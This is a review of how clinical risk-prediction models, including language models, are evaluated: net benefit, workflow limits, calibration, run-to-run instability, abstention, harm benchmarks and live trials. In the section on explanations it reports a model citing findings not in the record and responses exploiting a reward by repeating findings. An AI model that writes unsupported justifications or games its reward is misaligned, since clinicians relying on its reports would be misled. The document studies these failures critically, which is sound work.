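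A hospital that asks a language model for "high risk" or "low risk" lets the model choose the threshold. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, tested whether four Qwen and Llama models could adjust their answers to how bad each kind of error was. They gave the models eight facts about each of 768 women, asked whether her risk of diabetes was high or low, and stated how much worse a miss was than a false alarm, or the reverse, using 11 ratios and three phrasings. The answers shifted in the right direction for both kinds of error, and in the right order, in only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and phrasing. The models' internal representations separated high-risk from low-risk women about as well as conventional classifiers do, with an AUROC of about 0.83, so the failure was mostly in turning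 risk into a decision. These were older models, and newer ones may do better. For now it is safer for the hospital to get a probability from the model and choose the threshold itself.

### An alarm for ICU transfers

Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which new inpatients will move to the ICU, and a critical care nurse reviews everyone it flags. Of 10,000 patients, 450 will move (4.5%, as in EHRSHOT). The model flags 70% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 80% of the other patients unflagged (its specificity).

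| | Will move to the ICU | Won't | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | 315 | 1,910 | 2,225 |
| No alert | 135 | 7,640 | 7,775 |

About 14% of the alerts are right, so the nurse makes six unnecessary reviews for each useful one. A model with this sensitivity and specificity would normally have an AUROC of at least 0.75, which is higher than that of either zero-shot model on this task in EHRSHOT (0.688 and 0.707).

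Whether six unnecessary reviews are a fair price depends on B and H. Compared with alerting on nobody, the alarm gains B for each true positive and loses H for each false positive. Dividing the total by B and by the number of patients, N, gives the net benefit, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006:

net benefit = TP / N − (FP / N) × (H / B)

At the threshold p*, p*B = (1 − p*)H, so H / B equals the odds at the threshold, p* / (1 − p*). If one miss is as bad as nine false alarms, H / B is 1/9 and the net benefit is 0.0315 − 0.191 / 9, or about +0.010. If one miss is as bad as four false alarms, H / B is 1/4 and the net benefit is 0.0315 − 0.191 / 4, or about −0.016.

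| Policy | One miss as bad as nine false alarms | One miss as bad as four |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alert on no one | 0 | 0 |
| Use the alarm | +0.010 | −0.016 |
| Alert on everyone | −0.061 | −0.194 |

The unit of net benefit is true positives per patient, so a net benefit of +0.010 is worth as much as finding one case in every 100 patients with no false alarms. In the second column, the hospital would do better to switch the alarm off, although the alarm's sensitivity, specificity and AUROC are the same as in the first.

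The alarm is better than alerting on no one if the threshold is below 14%, the share of alerts that are right. It is better than alerting on everyone if the threshold is above 1.7%, the share of patients without an alert who go to the ICU. So it is the best of the three policies if a miss is between about 6 and 57 times as bad as a false alarm.

A hospital that is more concerned about false alarms could also keep the model and flag fewer patients. A decision curve accounts for this by recalculating the net benefit at each risk threshold, counting only patients whose predicted risk exceeds that threshold as alerts. The curve doesn't show which threshold to use. Vickers and colleagues warn against choosing the range of thresholds where a model performs best, because doctors should first decide which range is reasonable based on the harms of each type of error.

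Net benefit penalizes bad calibration because the threshold also sets the weight on false alarms. MedJev's predictions of death in hospital average 31.2%, which requires at least 24% of patients to have a predicted risk above 10%. Only 2.6% of patients died. If MedJev flagged exactly 24% of patients and caught every death, its net benefit at a 10% threshold would be 0.002, compared with 0.026 for a perfect alarm. If it flagged more than 26%, its net benefit would be negative however well it ranked patients. It almost certainly would flag more than that, because the 24% figure assumes that every flagged patient had a predicted risk of 100%. Recalibration would remove most of this problem.

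### Net benefit of language models

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends reporting AUROC, a calibration plot, and net benefit with a decision curve. Few studies of language models on patient records report all three. Lee and colleagues report AUROC, AUPRC, ECE and the Brier score (the average squared gap between prediction and outcome) for MedJev, but not net benefit. Shin and Kim compare their models by AUROC and AUPRC.

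One exception, *Large Language Models and Artificial Neural Networks for Assessing 1-Year Mortality* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), tested small Qwen-2 and Llama-3 models on the MIMIC-IV discharge records of 2,758 people who had survived a hospital stay for a heart attack. The models estimated each patient's risk of death within a year, and 17.2% of the patients died in that time. Discharge records are legitimate inputs here because the deaths came after discharge. At a 15% threshold, treating everyone had a net benefit of about 26 per 1,000 patients. Using Qwen-2 to choose whom to treat added 0.4 per 1,000 and using Llama-3 added 0.1, so neither was much better than treating everyone. A neural network trained on Swedish heart patients added 13.2 per 1,000, even though it predicted about twice as many deaths as occurred.

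Qwen-2 failed largely because it was poorly calibrated. At the study's best cutoff for the model, a stated risk of 55%, it caught 48% of the deaths and flagged 25% of the survivors. With false alarms weighted as before, this gives a net benefit of about 46 per 1,000, well above that of treating everyone. The figure is somewhat optimistic because Shi and colleagues chose the cutoff using the same patients from whom these results come. Llama-3 did worse than treating everyone even at its own best cutoff.

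Newer models can have the same problem. In *Multimodal GPT-5 for Predicting Poor Functional Outcomes After Intracerebral Hemorrhage*, Matsumoto, Ishihara and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 the emergency records and brain scans of 175 patients treated at a Japanese hospital for bleeding in the brain. The models predicted whether each patient would be dead or need help with daily life at discharge, which was the outcome for 79% of them. Zero-shot GPT-5 reached an AUROC of 0.85, the same as a model trained on 352 earlier patients.

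| Policy | AUROC | Net benefit at 50% threshold | Net benefit at 80% threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act on everyone | – | 0.59 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4.1, zero-shot | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5, zero-shot | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5, given the trained model's output | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.46 |

GPT-5 understated the risks, so at a 50% threshold it missed many patients who did badly, and acting on every patient was better than acting on its predictions. At 80% it was useful, but less so than GPT-4.1, which had a slightly lower AUROC. The intervals are wide because there were so few patients. The right threshold also depends on the action. Calling a stroke specialist would justify a low threshold, and a hospital with outcomes this bad would then call one for every patient. An 80% threshold would suit an action that does four times as much harm when the prediction is wrong as it does good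 when the prediction is right.

Recalibrated predictions have given better results. *Bio-Inspired Artificial Intelligence Multimorbidity Score for Human–Machine Clinical Risk Stratification* tested a language-model score for death within 5 or 10 years in several groups of patients and survey participants. In most groups, the score had a higher net benefit than five conventional indices, treating everyone or treating no one, at thresholds from 1% to 35%. It added little in one group, and its net benefit was negative at some low thresholds in another.

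Bao and colleagues build this check into their audit, which requires a model that predicts death to beat both default policies at every threshold from 2% to 10%. To test the audit, they included a model that leaks nothing and ranks patients with an AUROC of 0.76 but raises far too many alarms. It failed because it did no better than treating everyone at low thresholds and was harmful by 10%.

### When staff can review only 50 patients a day

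Net benefit is calculated as if staff could act on every alert. If the 10,000 patients in the ICU example arrive over 20 days at a large hospital group, the alarm goes off 111 times a day. Suppose the nurses can review only 50 of those alerts. If they choose at random, they find about seven of the day's 22 or so cases instead of 16, and the net benefit (counting one miss as bad as nine false alarms) falls from 0.010 to 0.005. Singh, Shah and Vickers call the net benefit under such a limit the realized net benefit (*Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*).

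The nurses would do better to start with the highest scores, and then only the top of the ranking matters. Imagine two models that rank the day's 500 patients. Model X puts half of the cases first and scatters the other half at random through the rest of the list. Model Y scatters all of the cases at random through the top half. Both have an AUROC of 0.75. The top 50 patients include about 12 cases with model X and 4 with model Y, which gives net benefits of about +0.016 and −0.002. If the nurses could review 250 patients, they would find more cases with model Y.

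The timing of a prediction can matter as much as its quality. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* (Mišić, Rajaram and Gabel, 2021) replayed 19,331 surgical admissions at a Los Angeles hospital, 969 of which led to an emergency readmission. In the simulation, a clinician sees up to eight high-risk patients each working day. Two of the models tested, HOSPITAL and LACE, are simple scores that need information from the day of discharge. The other two can make a prediction as soon as surgery ends.

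| Model | AUROC | Readmitted patients seen, Mondays only | Readmitted patients seen, Monday to Friday |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HOSPITAL | 0.717 | 86 | 437 |
| LACE | 0.737 | 91 | 456 |
| Regression without lab results | 0.728 | 155 | 502 |
| Regression with lab results | 0.854 | 258 | 672 |

On the Monday schedule, a clinician using the regression without lab results reached 70% more of the patients who would return than one using LACE, even though the regression had a slightly lower AUROC. With LACE, the clinician could choose only among people going home that Monday. Net benefit at a 10% threshold was 0.0050 for LACE and 0.0053 for the regression, so it would not have revealed this advantage. The advantage shrank when the clinician worked every weekday, because seeing more patients makes up for choosing them less well.

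### High risk and ability to benefit

A follow-up call can help a lower-risk patient more than a higher-risk one. For example, a man with end-stage liver disease who can't have a transplant goes home with an 80% risk of readmission within a month, which a nurse's call won't change. A woman goes home with five new heart drugs and a 25% risk, which a call would cut to 15% because the nurse would catch dosing mistakes. A hundred calls to patients like her would prevent ten readmissions, but a hospital that ranks patients by risk would call patients like him first and prevent none. He may well benefit from something else, such as palliative care at home, but his risk score doesn't show which care would help.

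Net benefit has the same limitation, because it gives every true positive the same value B. That is reasonable when an action reduces everyone's risk by a similar proportion. For example, a drug that prevents a fifth of heart attacks helps people at the highest risk most. It is less reasonable for readmission, because the patients most likely to return often have diseases that no treatment can slow.

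The best evidence on this question comes from *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, which describes NYUTron, a language model trained to predict readmission from discharge notes. In a test on 29,286 discharges, it predicted 82% of the readmissions, and 21% of its alerts were followed by one. Six physicians then reviewed 100 of the readmissions it had correctly predicted and judged that 27 had been preventable at discharge. If those 100 were typical, only about one alert in 18 concerned a preventable readmission. The physicians' judgement is uncertain because they knew how each case had turned out.

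A benchmark could in principle use preventable readmission as its label. Havranek, Bosancic and colleagues (2026), in *A probabilistic approach to enhance the efficiency of case finding*, note that attempts to identify preventable readmissions from coded data have missed many, so hospitals still have to read the charts. A model could instead predict how much a treatment would lower a patient's risk. Vickers and colleagues point to a version of decision curve analysis for such models, but training such a model requires evidence about treatment effects, ideally from randomized trials.

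### When a prediction changes the outcome

An accurate model can do harm if doctors use it to decide whom to treat. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer because of its side effects. The hospital reserves the treatment for the patients a model predicts will live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would have helped.

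In an invented example, 40 of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours survive six months with radiotherapy, and 20 survive without it. Of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours, 70 survive either way. When the hospital treats everyone, the model's AUROC is 0.65. After the hospital stops treating fast-growing tumours, 20 more people die within six months but the AUROC rises to 0.75, so anyone monitoring only the AUROC would conclude that the model had improved.

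A successful alert can make the model look less accurate. Suppose a ward has 100 patients with a 50% risk of deteriorating and 100 with a 10% risk, and treats neither group early. It then starts treating the first group early, and their risk falls to 20%. Thirty fewer patients deteriorate, but the AUROC falls from 0.74 to 0.60 and the predictions of 50% now look far too high. Each patient the alert saved counts as a false alarm. The hospital might then switch the model off or retrain it on the new records. A retrained model would learn that the warning signs are fairly harmless, much as the pneumonia model did with asthma.

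Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out when a change in AUROC indicates harm in a simple case with one yes-or-no warning sign and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one.

| Whom the hospital treats with the model | Whom it treated before | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
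| Patients at low risk | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at low risk | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

They also proved that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts to use it, it either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference to the outcome. The proof applies to decisions that affect the predicted outcome. A forecast of bed demand can stay calibrated and still be useful, because managers use it to arrange staff, not to change how long patients stay.

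This model is simpler than a real hospital, where doctors treat some patients and not others, records contain thousands of variables, and AUROC can fall simply because the patients have changed. So the table can't by itself show whether a deployed model helped patients, but it is a reason not to judge one by its accuracy alone. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that poor results like those of the Epic Sepsis Model could partly reflect alerts that helped patients, though they don't show that this happened.

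### What past records can show about a decision

Researchers can estimate some of a model's effect on decisions before anyone uses it, but each method relies on assumptions that a benchmark can't test. A decision curve needs only predictions and outcomes, which every benchmark has, so benchmark studies should include one. It assumes that the action helps every correctly flagged patient equally, that staff act on every alert, and that the chosen range of thresholds reflects the real harms.

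A simulation of the workflow can relax the second assumption by including schedules, limits and delays, but it still has to assume how well the action works. Mišić and colleagues assumed that seeing a clinician prevents 10% of readmissions, whoever the patient is. With the Monday schedule, the regression with lab results then prevents about 26 readmissions in the simulation, and LACE about 9. If seeing a clinician actually had no effect, neither would prevent any readmissions, but the simulation would still give the same results. Only live use can show how staff respond to alerts.

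The most ambitious method estimates the effect of the action from past treatment decisions. Researchers compare the outcomes of patients who had similar records but whose doctors treated them differently. To estimate the results of a new policy, they can give extra weight to patients who received the treatment the policy would have chosen. If doctors gave early ICU review to one in five patients with a certain kind of record, each reviewed patient counts as five.

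This works only if the record contains everything that influenced both the doctors' choice and the outcome. Suppose 100 patients have identical records, but 20 of them look grey and sweaty and nobody writes that down.

| | Reviewed early | Not reviewed early |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Looked unwell | 4 of 15 died (27%) | 2 of 5 died (40%) |
| Looked well | 0 of 5 died | 6 of 75 died (8%) |
| All, as the record shows them | 4 of 20 died (20%) | 8 of 80 died (10%) |

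Early review is associated with fewer deaths in both groups, but in the record it appears to double the risk of death. One way language models could improve such estimates is by using free-text notes, which might mention that a patient looked unwell. If the record doesn't contain that information, more data won't solve the problem.

*Prescriptive analytics for reducing 30-day hospital readmissions after general surgery* presents methods for choosing which patients should have a blood transfusion before surgery to raise a low red-cell level. The chosen transfusions lowered the number of readmissions that the paper's models predicted, and this result held under many different assumptions about how red-cell levels affect readmission. But no patient received a transfusion because of these methods, so the study did not test whether they reduce actual readmissions. A low red-cell level may also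 be a sign of the illness that brings patients back, in which case raising the level would not prevent their readmission.

Similar methods can compare whole programmes of care. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review of nursing research, describes two studies of one such programme, Low Risk Express Care. One study estimated that survival was highest when a clinic offered the programme and the patient enrolled, but that offering it slightly harmed patients who didn't enrol. A risk score for individual patients would not have shown this harm.

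Past data must also include examples of both choices among similar patients. If doctors have always sent patients with a certain kind of record straight to intensive care, the data can't show how those patients would have done on an ordinary ward, and any estimate must come from different kinds of patients. These gaps are largest for the most obvious emergencies, where a wrong recommendation would do the most harm.

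## Which safety failures do the scores miss?

An average score barely changes when a failure affects only a few patients, or when it helps about as many as it harms. Suppose a fault gives a random 1 in 500 patients a completely wrong risk estimate. About 99.6% of the patient pairs used to calculate AUROC include none of these patients, so AUROC can fall by at most about 0.004. A hospital has to look for such failures separately.

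### When the model gives no answer

A model that reasons in writing can reach its length limit, or stray from the required format, before it answers. The reasoning version of Shin and Kim's GLoC-EHR gave no answer in 2.6% of EHRSHOT cases. Its average AUROC is 0.771 when these cases are left out and 0.767 when each is scored as 0.5.

Neither figure reflects what would happen on a ward, where staff would see a blank for each unanswered case. Leaving the cases out ignores those patients. If most patients have a predicted risk of a few percent, a seemingly neutral score of 0.5 puts the unanswered ones near the top of the list, where staff would attend to them.

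Missing answers matter most if they fall on the sickest patients, whose records are often the longest. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 30 die. The model gives no answer for 26 patients, including 5 who die, and flags 20 of the other 25 deaths. If a paper leaves out the missing answers, it would report that the model caught 80% of deaths, when it caught only 67%. Dropping models from a comparison because they break the answer format hides the same problem.

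The rate of blanks also depends on the sampling settings. On MIMIC-IV, 99.6% of GLoC-EHR's responses reached an answer when Shin and Kim sampled them with some randomness, but only 91.2% (2,280 of 2,500) did when the model always chose the most likely next token. When a zero-shot model's reasoning stopped before reaching an answer, Shin and Kim added the opening of the answer themselves and then read off a probability. This fallback is sensible, but the resulting score applies only to a hospital that uses it too. A proper test counts every eligible patient, applies the fallback the hospital will use, and reports the blanks separately for patients with and without the outcome.

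### Different answers for the same patient

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so two runs on the same record can give different answers. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found variation even in models set to be deterministic. Part of that variation came from rounding, which differs slightly with the number of requests a server processes in a batch. The answer can therefore change even when the supplier hasn't replaced the model.

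In a test reported in *ClinSeekAgent* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1,800 questions about MIMIC-IV patients five times with identical settings. When it was given a prepared summary of each record, its overall F1 was between 57.3% and 57.8% in every run, but it gave the same answer all five times to only 74.9% of the questions. Many questions required a list, such as the next prescriptions, so one changed item counted as a different answer. Yes-or-no predictions were probably more stable. Still, the score changed between runs on 15.5% of the questions.

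The overall score hides changes in individual answers between runs because newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones. If 279 of the 1,800 answers (15.5%) were right or wrong by coin toss, the overall score would typically vary by less than half a percentage point between runs. But a doctor who reran the model on one patient could get a right answer the first time and a wrong one the second.

Single runs also make close comparisons between models unreliable. In *Evaluating the Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models for Medical Coding* (2025), Naliyatthaliyazchayil, Muthyala and colleagues gave each chatbot each prompt once. DeepSeek-R1 put 218 of 300 patients in the right readmission-risk category and OpenAI's o3 put 212. A rerun might reverse that six-patient difference.

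Longer outputs can vary more. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), a system reviewed each patient ten times, and its scores stayed close together (a standard deviation below 0.1) for only 27 of 190 patients. The automatic scorer varied about a fifth as much as the system, so most of the variation came from the reviews.

Bellibatlu and colleagues studied how models order tests, drugs and referrals in MedAgentBench, a simulated record system, by running 50 tasks five times each. With a typical amount of randomness, a version of Llama-3.1-8B placed orders in 43 of the tasks, and its orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 it placed an order in some runs and none in others, and in 28 a recorded value, a dose or the substance to be tested changed from run to run. In 22 of the 43, all five runs failed, so the benchmark score would not have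 shown that the orders varied. These were small, compressed models, and the rates may be much lower for leading ones.

The order of the record can also change a model's answer. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) found that rearranging the same evidence changed 29.0% to 52.9% of final diagnostic outcomes, partly because the models could settle on a diagnosis before they had received all of it. But when both versions had reached the same point with the same evidence, outcomes still differed in 6.2% to 20.6% of comparisons for all but one model, which usually answered too early for a useful comparison. When *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) reordered sentences in descriptions of children with suspected appendicitis, several language models had an accuracy close to 0.5, while a hybrid system that included a conventional model lost 5.2%.

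A hospital can test for these failures without knowing any patient outcomes. It can run the same records through the model several times, then again with the entries reordered and the question reworded, and count how many patients cross the alarm threshold between runs.

### Explanations that the record doesn't support

GLoC-EHR lists findings from the record before it answers. It first learned to do this by imitating explanations from a larger model, which had both the record and the true outcome in its prompt. GLoC-EHR receives the record as compressed numbers and can't quote it, so imitation could teach it to write findings that are plausible for such a patient but absent from the record. After this stage, 58% of the findings it cited matched no recorded event. Further training that rewarded matching findings reduced this to 44%.

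| Model | Cited findings with no match | Average AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLoC-EHR after imitation | 58% | 0.658 |
| GLoC-EHR after further training | 44% | 0.866 |
| GLoC-EHR after further training, without the evidence terms | 58% | 0.867 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, zero-shot | 6% | 0.549 |

The evidence terms are the reward for matching findings and a related penalty when the cited findings alone don't predict the outcome. Removing both left AUROC almost unchanged, so someone comparing the two versions by AUROC wouldn't notice that one had many more unsupported findings. Llama, by contrast, could copy genuine findings from its prompt but predicted hardly better than chance.

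Shin and Kim's test compares words, so the 44% isn't a rate of invented findings. If the record contains "renal failure" and the model writes "kidney failure", the test finds no match. It also accepts the word "Sodium" alone as support when the record shows low sodium, although the model hasn't stated whether the level was low or high. An earlier version of the reward was also easy to exploit. Responses that repeated findings ten or more times received an average reward of 0.63, compared with 0.15 for those with fewer than three repeats, so Shin and Kim changed the reward to count only the first mention.

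A model may cite a finding that is in the record but played no part in its prediction. GLoC-EHR has one memory for selected events and another that summarizes the whole record. In 2,062 cases, Shin and Kim hid the cited events from the first memory and reran the model. Its predicted probability moved by 0.013 on average, the same as when they hid uncited events. The summary may have supplied the hidden information, so this doesn't prove that the explanations were irrelevant. A stronger test would delete the cited events from the entire input and have clinicians check a sample of findings against the dated record.

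### How many cases can rule out a rare severe error?

If a model makes a severe error in 1 of every 1,000 patients, a test on 100 patients has a 90% chance of containing none. To rule out an error rate of p with 95% confidence, the test must be large enough that a model with that rate would get through it without an error only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

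By the rule of three, it takes about 3,000 cases with no severe errors to show with 95% confidence that the rate of severe errors is below 1 in 1,000. If one severe error occurs, the number of cases needed rises by more than half.

| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed if there are no errors | Cases needed if there is one error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
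| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

The cases must be independent of each other and resemble the patients the hospital will treat. Someone also has to check each output closely enough to notice a severe error, which usually takes the most work. MIMIC-IV has more than enough admissions, but its labels don't show whether following the model's output would have hurt anyone.

### Benchmarks that grade harm

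*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) grades the potential harm of a model's advice. It starts from 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions by how much harm taking or omitting them would cause. A language model then compares each tested system's written plan with these ratings. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians who rated the action agreed that the error was severe.

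In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma has had a serious reaction to an immunotherapy drug and wants to continue. GPT-5.5's answer was to cancel the next dose and refer her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer was to go ahead with a slower infusion and preventive drugs. Wu and colleagues present this as the weaker answer.

The latest tests, in mid-2026, covered 20 language models and four clinical AI tools that search medical sources. Their advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as not ordering an important test. Omissions are hard to catch because a doctor who trusts the tool has no wrong statement to notice.

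The comparison with doing nothing is fair where a patient would otherwise get no specialist advice, but it doesn't show that the systems are safe. The percentages also aren't rates of actual harm. The automatic grader often counts an action as omitted if the plan only implies it, and Wu and colleagues selected the cases. Those cases are outpatient questions, so they provide no direct evidence about a model that predicts readmission or death in hospital.

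NOHARM also has ten variants of each case, with changes that specialists judged irrelevant to the right advice. Every model did worse on the variants, which is further evidence of instability. Wu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.5 to 0.85 between results on versions of the same case, so by the formula used earlier for repeated lab tests, the 1,100 tasks are equivalent to only 116 to 183 independent cases. A model that made no severe errors on any of the tasks could still have a true severe error rate of around 2%.

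*IatroBench* (2026) scores harm from omissions on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 is the worst, and a model's score can vary widely between scenarios. GPT-5.2 scored 4 in one scenario where five other models scored 1 or 2, but it scored 0 in several others. Many of these scores come from a single response, so a rerun could change them.

### Wrong and missing entries

A nurse might type the creatinine of the 71-year-old woman in the first section as 21 instead of 2.1, or the laboratory might file the woman's result under another patient. A model may accept the wrong value, or treat the missing result as a sign that nothing was wrong. Benchmark records probably contain such mistakes, but nobody has marked them, so an overall score can't show how a model handles them. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite work in which clinical agents acted without noticing errors in a patient's identity.

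An agent can also act on false information about the record. MedAgentBench never sends an agent's orders to the record server, and it reports success for any order in a readable format. When Bellibatlu and colleagues sent orders to the server, the server rejected those addressed to one of the destinations the agents had used. In a hospital, an agent given the same false confirmation would continue as if the order existed.

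*DeVisE* (2025) changes vital signs in intensive care notes, from very low to very high, and examines how this affects a model's predictions of death and length of stay. A hospital could adapt this test by inserting an impossible value, removing an important one, or adding another patient's result. The hospital should decide beforehand whether the model should change its prediction, ignore the entry or alert someone.

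### Failure to abstain

A yes-or-no prompt doesn't let a model answer that it can't judge a patient, and AUROC gives no credit for declining. A hospital that sets aside only low-confidence answers may still miss errors, because a model's stated confidence can be much higher than its accuracy. *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B, a small older model, on 300 MIMIC-IV patients, about half of whom had acute kidney injury. Without examples, the model was right 49% of the time, and its average stated confidence was 0.86. With four solved examples and a list of the factors XGBoost relied on most, it was right 75% of the time, and its average stated confidence was 0.94.

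Qwen's stated confidence depended much more on the prompt than on the patient. With the four examples alone, Qwen was right for 65% of the 105 patients about whom XGBoost was most confident, while XGBoost was right for 99%. Qwen's average stated confidence for these patients was again 0.94. Qwen did about as well as XGBoost on patients for whom XGBoost was moderately confident, but staff could not have identified those patients from Qwen's stated confidence.

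Comparing repeated runs can sometimes reveal errors missed by a check on whether the model gathered enough evidence. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) describes a patient with an inflamed gallbladder whom a model misdiagnosed in its first run and diagnosed correctly in the next four. The evidence check accepted the wrong answer, but comparing the five runs would have exposed the disagreement.

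Checking whether a model's answers agree with each other can't reveal a mistake that it makes every time. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that models with higher self-consistency were more likely to repeat high-stakes clinical mistakes when the same situation appeared in different forms. Within a single model, though, consistency didn't predict which topics were most prone to mistakes.

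To test abstention, researchers should include patients the model isn't meant for, such as children, and records with most of the lab results removed. They should report both how many patients the model declines and how often it is wrong about the rest, since a model could avoid every error by declining everyone.

### What conventional risk models share

Many of these problems predate language models. XGBoost would also accept a creatinine of 21, and it would return a prediction for a child even if it was trained only on adults. The rule of three also applies to it. Explanations of conventional models are unreliable too. Dasula and colleagues note that different methods of explaining the same model often disagree about which inputs mattered most.

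Blank answers, variation between runs and fluent descriptions of findings that nobody recorded come mainly from generating text. An installed XGBoost model gives a correctly formatted number for every record, and the same number each time. It has no written question that could be reworded, and if it uses counts of codes, the order of the entries makes no difference.

A hospital can avoid much of this by reading the probability of "yes" directly, without written reasoning, which gives a number for every patient and involves no random sampling. Running the model on the hospital's own computers can also help. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran theirs on their own computers and got identical output every time when the model always chose the most likely token. Without written reasoning, the hospital would have no explanation to read, but that may matter little if staff can't rely on it. The hospital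 would still have to test whether the wording of the question and the order of the entries change the result.

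## What has happened in live care?

Past records can't show whether staff will act on a prediction or whether acting on it will help patients. Most of the live evidence comes from conventional risk models and from language models that comment on a clinician's own notes, neither of which does zero-shot risk prediction. This evidence suggests that a good AUROC doesn't ensure that patients benefit. Deaths fell when one hospital network introduced an early-warning system with an AUROC of 0.82. At another hospital, a model with an AUROC of 0.80 did not detectably reduce blood clots, and doctors followed only a quarter of the recommendations based on it.

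### From silent trial to routine use

A hospital can introduce a model in stages, exposing more patients to its effects at each one.

| Stage | What the hospital does | What it can learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silent trial | Runs the model on live records but hides the output | Whether the model works on data as they arrive, with late results and missing entries |
| Small supervised use | Shows the output to a few staff and observes them | Whether staff see it in time, understand it and act on it |
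| Randomized or stepped rollout | Compares patients treated with and without the model | Whether patients do better |
| Monitoring | Keeps checking predictions, actions and harms | Whether the model still works after medicine, staff or software change |

In a stepped rollout, hospitals or wards start using a model on different dates, ideally in random order, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. Few models had reached this stage of testing when *Predicting Patient Deterioration* (2021) reviewed 46 papers on early-warning tools. Of those papers, 37 used only past data and one was a randomized trial.

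Supervised use can reveal problems that no benchmark covers. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, developed a language-model tool that checks clinicians' work. In one early design, the tool gave its comments when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. In another early design, dismissing a red warning made the tool recheck notes the clinician was still typing, which could produce another red warning.

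### NYUTron's silent trial

*Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* reports a silent trial of NYUTron, NYU Langone Health's readmission model. From January to April 2022, the model processed each discharge note as soon as a doctor signed it, and nobody acted on the output.

| Test of NYUTron | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Random sample of notes from the same years as the training notes | 0.841 |
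| Notes from the seven months after the training period | 0.802 |
| Live notes, January to April 2022 | 0.787 |

A retrospective test split by date predicted live performance fairly well, unlike the usual random split, because most of the drop appeared as soon as the researchers tested the model on later notes.

NYUTron's predictions are not zero-shot. The researchers trained it on 7.25 million of the health system's own notes, then on about 392,000 discharge notes labelled with whether the patient was readmitted. With 10,000 labelled notes instead of 392,000, its AUROC was only about 0.75. The trial therefore shows that a locally trained language model can keep most of its accuracy in live use, but it does not show how well a model that is only prompted would perform.

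In the trial, physicians reviewed 100 correctly predicted readmissions, of which 39 were planned. The model's average probability was 82% for the planned readmissions and 32% for the unplanned ones. A nurse who started with the highest scores would have called many patients whose readmission was already scheduled.

### Kaiser's Advance Alert Monitor

*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) studied a program at Kaiser Permanente, a large health system in California. The program uses a logistic regression model trained on 649,418 hospitalizations. Every hour, the model estimates each ward patient's risk of dying on the ward or making an unplanned move to the ICU within 12 hours. A risk of 8% triggers an alert. At that threshold, the model catches 49% of deteriorating patients and produces about one new alert a day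 for every 35 patients.

Ward staff don't see the scores. Specially trained nurses at another site check the record of each flagged patient and call a rapid-response nurse, who examines the patient and contacts the doctor. The doctor can start treatment, move the patient to the ICU or arrange palliative care.

Kaiser introduced the program at 19 hospitals between August 2016 and January 2019. Escobar and colleagues compared hospitalizations in which a patient reached the alert threshold before and after the hospital started the program. Patients died within 30 days in 20.4% of the 28,462 hospitalizations before the start and 15.8% of the 15,487 after it. After adjustment for illness severity, other patient differences and trends over time, the risk of death was 16% lower with the program (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). That is about 3 deaths avoided per 1,000 ward patients.

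The study also checked whether staff might be neglecting patients for whom the software raised no alert, a danger that benchmarks can't detect. Those patients' adjusted risk of death was 0.97 times what it had been without the program (interval 0.93 to 1.02), and there was no sign of serious harm to them.

Still, this was not a randomized trial. The researchers randomized the order of only the first three hospitals, and much of the comparison group came from earlier years. They found no clear change in treatment that would explain the lower mortality, and they couldn't rule out a broader change in hospital culture. They also counted patients with incomplete follow-up as survivors. Follow-up seems to have ended with the study in February 2019, when every hospital had the program, so only the program group's deaths may have been undercounted. But about 1,000 of that group's hospitalizations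 would fall in the last month, too few to explain most of the difference in mortality.

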